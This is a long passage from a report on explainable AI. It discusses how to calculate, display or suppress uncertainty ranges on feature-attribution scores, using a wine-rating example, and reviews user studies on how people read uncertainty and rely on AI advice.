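Some experts want to know what a score is based on even when they agree with it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed clinicians trying out a system that estimates infants' risk of cerebral palsy from video. For one infant, the system gave a risk of 1%, which matched the clinicians' own conclusion, but one clinician was troubled because she couldn't see what the figure was based on. The developers then added a graph of the prediction for every five seconds of video, so that she could rewatch the relevant moments and judge for herself. A winemaker has no video to watch, but can measure a wine's alcohol again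 if the chart still gives some reason to doubt the alcohol score.

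## What users do when the uncertainty is shown

In the wine experiment, the Show display, which prints a range beside each score, slowed people down without measurably improving their decisions. Interviews and later studies suggest this is because some people use such ranges well, some misread them, and often they can't do anything useful with them.

### Calculating the ranges

Wang and colleagues calculated the ranges by simulation. A program takes the wine's alcohol reading, adds a random error of the kind the meter makes, and computes the alcohol score again. It does this many times and measures how far the scores spread. In the running example, the explainer's weight is 3 points per percentage point of alcohol, so errors of −0.8, −0.3, +0.4 and +0.9 turn the score of +2.5 into +0.1, +1.6, +3.7 and +5.2. After enough draws, the middle 90% of the scores run from about −0.5 to +5.5, which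 the display shows as +2.5 ± 3.0.

If the weight stays fixed, multiplying it by the error of ±1.0 gives the same answer without a simulation. Simulation is more useful when the weight changes with the reading, as it can when LIME explains a non-linear predictor. It also works for Integrated Gradients. Wang and colleagues made 50 draws per wine when they prepared their user studies. With 50 draws, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10%, so ±3.0 might come out as ±2.7 or ±3.3.

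The range for the whole rating is less obvious. Suppose the score for vinegar taint has a range of ±1.0 and the other three inputs are exact. One interviewee noticed that the ranges on the scores did not add up to the range on the rating, and Wang and colleagues explained that one has to add their squares:

$$\sqrt{3.0^2+1.0^2}=\sqrt{10}\approx 3.2$$

A wine rated 52.3 therefore has a range of about 49.1 to 55.5. The rule comes from the formula for the variance of a sum, where *A* and *B* are the errors in the two scores:

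$$\mathrm{Var}(A+B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

If the errors are independent, their covariance is zero and their variances add. A variance is the square of a standard deviation, and for normally distributed errors each ± number is the same multiple of a standard deviation (about 1.64), so the squares of the ± numbers add too. A wine whose alcohol score is 3 points too high will only occasionally also have a vinegar score that is at least 1 point too high. Adding the ranges directly would give ±4.0, which would contain the true rating about 96% of the time instead of the intended 90%.

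The rule fails if the errors are related. A diluted sample, for example, would make both readings too low, which would make the alcohol score too low and the vinegar score too high. These errors would partly cancel, so the range could shrink to as little as ±2.0. Refitting LIME for each draw can also link the scores, because an error in the alcohol reading may change the weight on vinegar taint. In such cases, the program should add up the scores within each draw and measure the spread of the totals.

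### From violin plots to plus-or-minus numbers

Wang and colleagues originally drew the simulated scores as violin plots, shapes along the chart's axis that are widest where scores came up most often and narrow towards the rare ones. A violin plot can show an uneven spread of scores, which a single number cannot. In the earlier example, the predictor adds 3 points per percentage point of alcohol above 12% and nothing below. For a reading of 12.2% with an error of ±1.0, the score is +0.6, but the plausible scores run from 0 to +3.6, and more than a third of them are exactly 0. A violin plot would have a bulge at 0 and a long tail to the right. A label of +0.6 ± 1.8 would wrongly suggest that alcohol might lower the rating.

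In an online pilot, however, many lay users had trouble learning to read the violin plots well enough to pass a comprehension test. Wang and colleagues replaced the plots with a table that showed each chemical property with a reading, a small bar, a numerical score and the score's uncertainty, such as ±1.0. They told participants that the true value had a 90% chance of being within this range.

The Baseline display already gave the uncertainty of each reading and of the total rating, and Show added only the ranges on the individual scores. The experiment therefore tested whether a breakdown of the uncertainty helps people who already know that the rating is uncertain. It did not test the effect of hiding the uncertainty altogether.

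### How interviewees used the ranges

The 12 interviewees, nearly all of them students, tried three of the four displays on one or two wines while thinking aloud. Several used the ranges to find the source of the uncertainty. One woman thought the ±1.9 beside the total rating on the Baseline display was "a random estimation of uncertainty". When the scores had ranges too, she understood where the 1.9 came from and trusted the system more.

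Another interviewee noticed that a small uncertainty in the alcohol reading could lead to a larger one in its score. She wanted to know exactly how a change in the reading would change the score. With a fixed weight, she could have worked this out from the display by dividing the score range by the reading range. Ranges of ±3.0 and ±1.0 imply 3 points per percentage point. Few lay users would think of this calculation, however.

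Some people counted the same uncertainty twice. One man gave a wider range for the wine's rating than he had with Baseline because, in addition to the ±1.9 on the total, "the subscores also have high uncertainty" ("subscores" was the study's term for the scores). But the ±1.9 already included the scores' uncertainty. In the example above, treating the two as separate sources of error would widen the range from ±3.2 to about ±4.5.

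Others looked at only one end of the range, so the same range could lead two people to opposite decisions. Two interviewees who wanted to be cautious focused on the worst case and lowered their estimates. One of them became more confident about rejecting a wine after seeing how low its alcohol score could be. A third focused on the best case and leaned towards accepting borderline wines because the score "has a chance to be above 50".

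Either approach can be reasonable, depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the bottom of a 90% range is exactly 50, the wine has only about a 5% chance of deserving less than 50, so rejecting it makes sense only if selling a bad wine is at least 19 times as bad as discarding a good one. Always assuming the worst would have worked badly in the main experiment, where the ranges of 29 of the 30 wines included 50 and half of the wines deserved to be accepted. Someone who did so would have rejected nearly all of the wines and been right about half the time. Someone who always assumed the best would have accepted nearly all of them and also been right about half the time.

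This may be one reason Show did not improve decisions. If almost every wine comes with the same warning, the warning doesn't help users decide which wines to worry about.

The interviewee who expected a positive score for vinegar taint but saw −0.1 ± 1.0 used the range in yet another way. Her reasoning was partly sound, since a score with that range has about a 43% chance of being above zero, but she then put it at +1.1, which is above the top of the range. The range also covered only errors in measuring the vinegar, so it didn't support her objection that the system had misjudged what a low reading means, though she may have been right about that.

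Most interviewees were as confident with the ranges as without them. In the main experiment, reactions to Show depended on how well people tolerate uncertainty. More tolerant participants gave estimates averaging 2.1 points from the system's rating, compared with 3.6 for less tolerant participants. This exploratory finding suggests that the same ranges can leave some users comfortable with a rating and lead others to depart from it.

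### Bands that professionals misread

The interviewees generally understood that a larger ± number meant more doubt, but graphs can make even this hard to see. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, 16 hospital staff, including 12 ward managers or assistant ward managers, used 30-day forecasts of care demand and staff absences. A dark line showed the forecast, and in some versions a lighter band showed the range of likely values. One version also had a graph of how well past forecasts had performed.

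Participants had to pick days that fitted a description. The table shows their average scores, where 1 means picking all the right days and no wrong ones.

| Question | Line only | Line and band | Line, band and past performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need a change of staffing? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
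| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | Not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | Not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The staff did well on the practical questions and badly on the two about uncertainty. Many looked for the day when the band was highest or lowest instead of the day when it was widest. A note beside the graph explained how to read the band, but the mistakes continued.

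The bands did not noticeably worsen staff's answers to the practical questions. Their clearest drawback was lower confidence, which averaged 5.00 out of 7 with the line only and 3.94 with the band. Confidence averaged 4.44 when staff could also see past performance, but they always saw this version last, so practice may have raised their confidence.

Participants also doubted that the information was useful. Of 44 comments about the bands and the note, 23 were negative and only five positive. One person asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty??" Another suggested planning for extra staff on days when the forecast of absences is very uncertain. Nine wanted the system to explain its forecasts, and one of them wondered why absences were predictable on some days but not on others. A Show display partly answers such questions by dividing the total uncertainty among the inputs.

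Other formats may be easier to use. The nurse-scheduling paper cites research by Cao and colleagues on skin cancer screening, in which expressing uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust how much they relied on the system. For a wine rated 52.3, a frequency could read "about 12 in 100 wines like this deserve less than 50". Users could then see the chance of a wrong decision directly, without interpreting a band or adding up squares.

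### Whether visible uncertainty stops people following wrong advice

Hiding uncertainty may lead users to follow wrong predictions, but showing it won't necessarily stop them. In *Investigating intelligibility for uncertain context-aware applications*, Lim and Dey (2011) studied applications that use sensors to identify a person's location or nearby sounds. They suspected that explanations might do harm when an application was very uncertain. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, explanations raised trust when uncertainty was low and lowered it when uncertainty was high, even if the application had behaved correctly.

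Users in that study clearly noticed the uncertainty. But a display that lowers trust in every doubtful output makes people less likely to follow both right and wrong answers. It improves decisions only if it reduces reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured both effects. They gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking websites, with a language model's verdict on whether each claim was true. The model was right about four claims and wrong about four. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. They had five minutes and could open the two documents the model had based its answer on.

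One group saw explanations of why the model was more or less certain, another saw ordinary explanations of the verdict, and a third saw no real explanation. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model judged this false, with 31% certainty. According to the uncertainty explanation, the model was more certain because one document contradicted the claim, but less certain because some phrases in the same document agreed with it. One of those phrases came from a headline denying that a professor had made the claim. An attentive reader could see that the model was less certain partly because it had misread the headline.

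| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right advice | 71.4% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong advice | 32.1% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Difference | 39.3 points | 36.6 points | 37.3 points |

Of the three groups, people who saw uncertainty explanations used advice least often, whether it was right or wrong. The difference between how often people used right advice and how often they used wrong advice, which measures how well they told the two apart, was nearly the same in all three groups. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the advice. Each group made only about 280 decisions about wrong advice, so the study could have missed a small effect. At most, explaining uncertainty seems to have made people slightly more cautious in general.

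All three groups also saw the model's certainty as a percentage, so the study does not compare showing uncertainty with hiding it. People responded to the percentage: they followed 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But Warren and colleagues had chosen the claims so that the model was wrong equally often at both levels, so favoring the more certain verdicts could not improve anyone's decisions. It would help with a model that is more accurate when it is more certain.

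The documents probably helped people spot wrong verdicts more than the certainty figure did. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of decisions and the certainty figure in 31%. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, compared with 57% with a verdict explanation and 55% with an uncertainty explanation. Explaining the model's uncertainty therefore reduced checking about as much as explaining its verdict did. Some people may have felt less need to check the documents themselves because they already had a list of reasons for doubt.

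*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* concludes that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. Five medical experts who saw the scores each judged nine classifications of blood cells, six of which were wrong, and they agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong predictions. This evidence is weaker than it first appears because so few experts each judged so few cases.

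That conclusion is plausible, but there was no group without scores, so nobody knows whether the scores reduced agreement. Three of the six wrong predictions also had low uncertainty scores, which gave experts who took the scores seriously a reason to agree. The study therefore mixes cases where the user ignores a good warning with cases where the system fails to give one.

The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the model uncertain. This tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low scores. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong prediction because the model's uncertainty matched their own, which they apparently took as a sign that the model understood the image.

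### Ranges that lead to an action

The same paper has a good example of uncertainty that someone could act on. A model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer, with an overall uncertainty of 0.916. The method divided this figure among the man's characteristics and assigned more than half of it to a single yes-or-no entry, "Smoker". An oncologist commented, "We must know how much he smokes." Although this method measures something different from the spread of an ordinary score, the example shows that breaking down the uncertainty can suggest what to find out next, as well as showing that the prediction is doubtful.

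Ranges can also describe what would change a prediction. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 236 people estimated house prices in the Netherlands with help from an AI. Some saw how a house's features would have to differ for the predicted price to be 50,000 lower, with either a single value or a range for each feature. Others saw ordinary feature attributions or no explanation.

In the first 20 estimates, people who saw ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who saw no explanation, but people who saw single values or attributions did not. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, although the paper calls the ranges clearly superior. In the next 20 trials, participants predicted the AI's price without first seeing its prediction or explanation, and no group did better than the others. The ranges therefore helped people judge a particular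 house but did not measurably improve their understanding of the AI.

The ranges also increased reliance on the AI, as described earlier. This was probably good, because participants' own estimates tended to be further from the true price than the AI's. But the study did not vary the AI's accuracy, so it does not show whether people would have relied less on a less accurate AI.

These ranges did not account for measurement error, but a designer could combine the two. In the running example, the wine is rated 52.3 and each percentage point of alcohol adds 3 points, so the rating would drop below 50 if the true alcohol content were about 0.8 percentage points lower than the reading. The meter can easily be wrong by that much, so the inspector has a reason to measure again. A sentence explaining this might be easier to use than +2.5 ± 3.0, though nobody appears to have tested it.

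An inspector can also use the range on each score to decide what to measure. In the example with ±3.0 for alcohol and ±1.0 for vinegar taint, the wine has about a 12% chance of deserving less than 50. The table shows what happens if the inspector remeasures one of the two with an exact instrument and the new reading confirms the old one.

| Check | Range of the rating | Chance that the wine deserves less than 50 |
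|---|---|---|
| None | ±3.2 | 12% |
| Vinegar taint | ±3.0 | 10% |
| Alcohol | ±1.0 | Less than 0.1% |

Measuring the alcohol again would remove most of the uncertainty in the total, while measuring the vinegar again would remove very little. Uncertainties add as squares, so alcohol accounts for nine tenths of the variance. A user who compared alcohol's ±3.0 with vinegar's ±1.0 would underestimate the advantage of rechecking the alcohol but would still choose the right check. The choice would be much harder if the user saw only the ±3.2 on the total, or only the ranges on the readings, which are in different units.

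For a wine rated 58, the same range runs from 54.8 to 61.2, so the inspector can accept it without measuring anything. Showing the ranges is therefore most useful when only some cases are close to the threshold and the user can do something about those. In the wine experiment, nearly every wine was close to the threshold and participants could not repeat a measurement, so they had to read the extra numbers but could not use them to decide which wines to measure again.

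## Choosing how much to suppress and how to present it

A designer's early decisions can make later ones unnecessary. For example, if the winery can measure the alcohol again, nobody has to choose a value for λ.

### The purpose of the chart

An auditor who wants to know how the predictor treats alcohol needs the original scores, because suppression changes the scores but not the predictor. Error ranges are fine here, since they add information without changing the scores. The company should store the original scores for every wine, even if inspectors work with suppressed charts. Otherwise, an auditor would need λ, the measurement errors and the copies that LIME drew to reconstruct them from the suppressed scores.

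Uncertainty matters only if it could change the inspector's decision whether to accept the wine. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* makes this point about medical prediction models. Doctors typically use a 10% ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease as the threshold for prescribing statins. A range from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because it lies entirely above the threshold, while a much narrower range from 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes the threshold. By the same reasoning, a wine rated 58 needs no suppression.

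### Measuring again, retraining or suppressing

*Uncertainty analysis*, a guide for British government analysts from the Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit, advises reducing the uncertainty they identify where possible. For a winery, this means taking a better measurement. A wine rated 52.3 has about a 10% chance of deserving a rating below 50, so an exact second reading is worth taking if it costs less than a tenth of what the winery loses by selling a bad wine. For a wine rated 51, the winery could pay nearly three times as much.

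If better readings are impossible or too expensive to get, the designer can retrain the predictor to rely less on the uncertain ones. In the simulation by Wang and colleagues, retraining made the ratings steadier under noise, and a mild penalty also made them more accurate. Suppressing the explanation did neither. The scores from the two methods were more than five times closer to each other than to the unsuppressed scores, so the charts looked much the same, and a designer can't choose between the methods by comparing bars.

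Retraining requires access to the training process, which a company that buys its rating system may not have. Retraining also lacks evidence from users, since Wang and colleagues left it out of their user studies to keep the predictions the same in every display.

Suppressing the explanation makes most sense when nobody can repeat the measurement or change the predictor. Even then, the designer should check whether the predictor was trained on equally noisy readings, because if it was, suppression would discount the same error twice.

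### Setting the penalty weight

Wang and colleagues recommend moderate suppression and think it is worth letting users adjust the amount. They suggest designers could set λ by user preference or by Expected Faithfulness Distance.

The amount of suppression users prefer can conflict with what makes an explanation faithful. Most interviewees were comfortable with strong suppression, but one thought a score should shrink only a little or by half, because she didn't know whether the suppressed scores were accurate. For a single uncorrelated input, halving the score is too much unless the reading is very poor. With errors as large as those in the user studies, it makes the explanation less faithful than no suppression.

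A slider for λ could also let users choose the answer they want. If a wine has an original rating of 49.8 and a suppressed rating of 50.1, an inspector who wants to accept it only has to move the slider far enough. In the wine experiment, people who dislike uncertainty gained the most confidence from suppression, so they may well choose the strongest setting, whether or not it suits the data.

*U-Lens* (2026), a tool that marks uncertain passages in long answers from language models, gives users a safer kind of control because it changes how much information they see but not the information itself. Users can adjust how important an uncertain passage must be to appear in a list, and open a card with more detail. A wine chart could similarly let users choose which error ranges to display while λ stays fixed.

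Designers should also avoid choosing λ by how steady the scores are. In the simulation, the scores kept getting steadier as λ increased, even after the explanation began to get less faithful. For example, a chart that always gave alcohol a score of zero would be perfectly steady.

The designer can reasonably start with the reference value of λ, which matches the actual measurement error, and reduce it if the scores start to mislead.

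#### Stopping before a score changes sign

One simple rule is to stop increasing λ before any score changes sign. In the two-input example from earlier, alcohol is uncertain and has a weight of 2, while sulphites are exact and have a weight of 0.3. Their correlation among LIME's copies is −0.5. The penalty's strength, *k*, is proportional to λ.

The weight of sulphites falls by half as much as the weight of alcohol, because the correlation is −0.5. It therefore reaches zero when alcohol has lost 0.6 and has a weight of 1.4. Putting this into the formula for alcohol's weight gives

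$$\frac{2\times 0.75}{0.75+k}=1.4,\qquad k\approx 0.32$$

| Penalty *k* | Weight of alcohol | Weight of sulphites |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | +0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1.76 | +0.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.50 | +0.05 |
| 0.32 | 1.40 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | −0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0.86 | −0.27 |

If the alcohol error is half a standard deviation and the copies vary as much as the training data, the reference value of λ gives a *k* of 0.25, which is just within the limit. Halving the score, as the interviewee suggested, would go past the limit and give sulphites a weight of −0.2.

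If the error is a full standard deviation, the reference value gives a *k* of 1, so the designer would have to reduce λ by about two thirds, to 0.32. For a linear predictor, averaged over all wines, a λ of 0.32 still achieves about 77% of the best possible improvement in Expected Faithfulness Distance.

The check takes little compute because a program can reuse LIME's copies and the predictor's outputs, refitting only the linear model for each value of λ. It also catches sign changes that users would never report because the new sign matches what they believe.

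However, several other problems can occur without a change of sign:

- With a correlation of +0.5, the weight of sulphites can rise from 0.3 to almost 1.3 while alcohol's weight falls almost to zero.
- The alcohol score that shrank from −6.1 to −0.1 kept its sign, although the main reason to reject the wine had practically disappeared.
- All five scores in the original wine display kept their signs, but sulphites replaced alcohol as the main reason for the rating.
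- The total can cross 50 and change the advice.

The limit can also be too strict. An input with a weight of only 0.01 would change sign at a *k* below 0.01, so a bar too short to see would rule out nearly all suppression. A designer could ignore such bars and add separate limits for the other problems, such as requiring the uncertain input to keep at least 60% of its score and the total to stay on the same side of 50.

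The limit also varies from wine to wine. If λ varied with it, a short alcohol bar could mean something different on every chart. It is probably better to use the same λ for all wines, low enough that sign changes are rare in a sample of past cases.

### Which view comes first

Wang and colleagues recommend showing both explanations together, with the unsuppressed one (Show) as the primary view and the suppressed one (ShowSuppress) as a supplement. They also recommend that designers remind users that the two serve different purposes.

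In the experiment, participants saw the suppressed chart first and were told to use it. The recommended arrangement is the opposite, so the gains in trust and correct decisions may not carry over to it.

The recommendation also fits poorly with the paper's advice to show error ranges on scores when suppression has made those ranges small. Wang and colleagues worry that large ranges will make users anxious and slow, but users will see those large ranges first if Show is the primary view.

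Showing the original view first still seems right, because that view explains the rating the predictor actually gave and lets users see how much the rating depends on a doubtful reading before they see an adjusted version.

Switching between views takes some learning. One interviewee found suppression confusing and switched repeatedly between the two charts for about a minute before he understood suppression. This prompted Wang and colleagues to add the mouse-over comparison. A minute is fine during training, but participants in the main experiment spent only about 15 seconds on each wine with Baseline.

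Recent guidance generally favours a short summary with more detail available. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains when the agency does not regulate software for health professionals as a medical device. It recommends that such software tell users about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values, put the information most relevant to the decision first, and make further detail available. The guidance does not mention suppression, but a warning about a doubtful reading would fit in the summary, with the suppressed scores among the details.

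The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions does not meet its standard for independent review, because a professional is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for a recommendation. A second chart would not help a professional who lacks that time.

*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) likewise recommends layered displays and warns that alarmist communication can make a system appear unreliable. These recommendations are plausible, but the details of a display can have unexpected effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on decisions made with a language model. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. Marking it on the relations between parts of the answer made people check outside sources less.

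Preferences also differ. In the wine interviews, one person preferred Suppress to ShowSuppress because the extra ranges were too much information. Another found ShowSuppress more helpful but trusted it less, because the ranges showed that the system could be wrong. That lower trust may be a good result if the designer wants trust to match accuracy. In a pilot study, participants who could read graphs well trusted a chart with violin plots more than an ordinary one, so a detailed view may suit specialists even if it confuses lay users.

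Whichever view comes first, the main rating should stay the same when users switch between views. In the wine example, the predictor's rating is 52.3, but the suppressed scores add up to 52.6. The suppressed chart could keep the rating at 52.3 and add a row of −0.3 labelled "difference from the system's rating". Users would then see that suppression had changed only the explanation.

A stable rating also makes record-keeping easier. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), clinicians worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with a recommendation that stayed in a patient's record. If a system produced two ratings on opposite sides of a threshold, its users could face that problem whichever rating they followed.

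### Telling users why a score is small

The tutorial in the wine experiment told participants that, after suppression, "the system depends less on uncertain readings". This is true of the total on the suppressed chart but not of the predictor. A better notice would explain that the score is small because the measurement is poor and that alcohol still matters:

> We lowered alcohol's score from +2.5 to +1.3 because the alcohol reading is uncertain (±1.0 percentage points), but alcohol is still important to the system's rating. We raised the score for sulphites from +0.9 to +1.4 because they are partly standing in for alcohol. This does not mean that sulphites improve the wine. The system's rating is still 52.3 and depends on the uncertain alcohol reading, so we recommend measuring the alcohol again before relying on a rating this close to 50.

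The last sentence should appear only if the error could change the decision and the user can repeat the measurement. The Analysts Uncertainty Toolkit's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* recommends reporting the sources of uncertainty and the steps analysts have taken or could take to reduce it. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* also wanted clear advice. One said that a label such as "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

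The notice also has to be easy to see. In a separate task in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, hospital staff received suggestions for changing a shift plan, with short explanations in grey text. Three of the 16 participants never noticed the explanations. The paper recommends a brief, prominent reason with more detail on demand, worked examples of how to read uncertainty, and advice about what to do.

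Even a clear notice could reassure people too much. Eye tracking in the same study showed that explanations reduced the median share of viewing time that staff spent on the shift plan itself from 71% to 64%. Staff accepted about as many suggestions with explanations (4.5 out of six) as without (4.4). The paper suggests that reading the explanation partly replaced checking the plan. A notice that said only "adjusted for measurement error" might similarly lead a wine inspector to think that someone had already dealt with the problem.

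### Testing the display

Nobody appears to have tested this wording or the recommended order of views, so a designer should try them on users before relying on them. The test should include both right and wrong ratings and separate cases with doubtful readings from cases with exact ones.

| Wines in the test | What they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Right rating, exact readings | Whether users follow good advice |
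| Right rating, doubtful reading | Whether suppression prevents needless rejections |
| Wrong rating caused by a doubtful reading | Whether suppression hides a useful warning |
| Wrong rating despite exact readings | Whether extra trust makes users miss other errors |

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* used a similar plan but included no correct predictions with high uncertainty. A test of suppression would need such cases, because suppression could help most in them.

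To find out whether the scores in the bars or the total rating affects users, an experimenter can vary them separately. One group would see the original scores and rating, and another the suppressed scores and rating. A third would see the original scores with the suppressed rating, and a fourth the suppressed scores with the original rating, both with an extra row to make the numbers add up. All the groups should get equally neutral instructions that don't tell them which version to use.

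The main results should be how often participants follow right ratings and, separately, how often they follow wrong ones. Participants should also be able to measure an input again, for a small fee or after a short wait, so that the test can show whether suppression discourages checking. Asking them how much the rating would rise with more alcohol would test their understanding.

Such a test needs more people than the wine experiment, which had about 52 per display. Suppose people follow 60% of wrong ratings with the original chart, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual .05 threshold. This takes about 350 independent responses to wrong ratings for each display. If each person sees six wrong ratings and their responses have a correlation of 0.2, the number of responses needed doubles, which means about 120 people per display.

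Lay users and experts need separate tests, because experts may reject a score that contradicts what they know while lay users accept it. Experts may still be misled, however. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study of primary care physicians and lay people indicating that explanations can do more harm than good in some situations. Recruiting 120 winemakers or doctors for every display is hard, so each expert could use all the displays in random order, judging different cases with each.

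Records of ordinary use are a poor substitute for an experiment. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that logs of conversations with AI systems show what users say next but little about their private beliefs or later decisions. A winery's logs would at least show which wines inspectors accepted, but not whether the inspectors had noticed the doubtful reading.

Some participants should also learn the true rating after each decision, as users eventually would in practice. Halfway through, the experimenter could replace the poor alcohol meter with an exact one and tell all participants about the change. If people who had used suppressed charts still gave alcohol too little weight, they had probably learned that alcohol was unimportant, rather than that it was badly measured.

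### Displays for different situations

"Evidence" in this table means results from users or simulations, and "argument" means reasoning or calculation that no one has tested on users.

| Situation | Suggested display | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the predictor | Original scores with error ranges | Argument |
| Rating far from the threshold | Original scores, without suppression | Argument |
| Rating near the threshold, and the user can measure again | Original scores with ranges and a prompt to repeat the measurement | Argument, with some evidence from interviews that users want advice they can act on |
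| Rating near the threshold, no new measurement possible, and a very accurate predictor | Original scores first, moderately suppressed scores beside them | Evidence that suppression increased trust and correct decisions when every rating was right; argument for the order of the views |
| Predictor often wrong | Original scores with ranges, without suppression | Argument |
| Predictor retrained to rely less on noisy inputs | Ordinary explanation of the new predictor | Evidence from a simulation, but not from users |
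| Lay users who need error ranges | Plus-or-minus numbers instead of violin plots | Evidence from a pilot study that many lay users struggled with violin plots |
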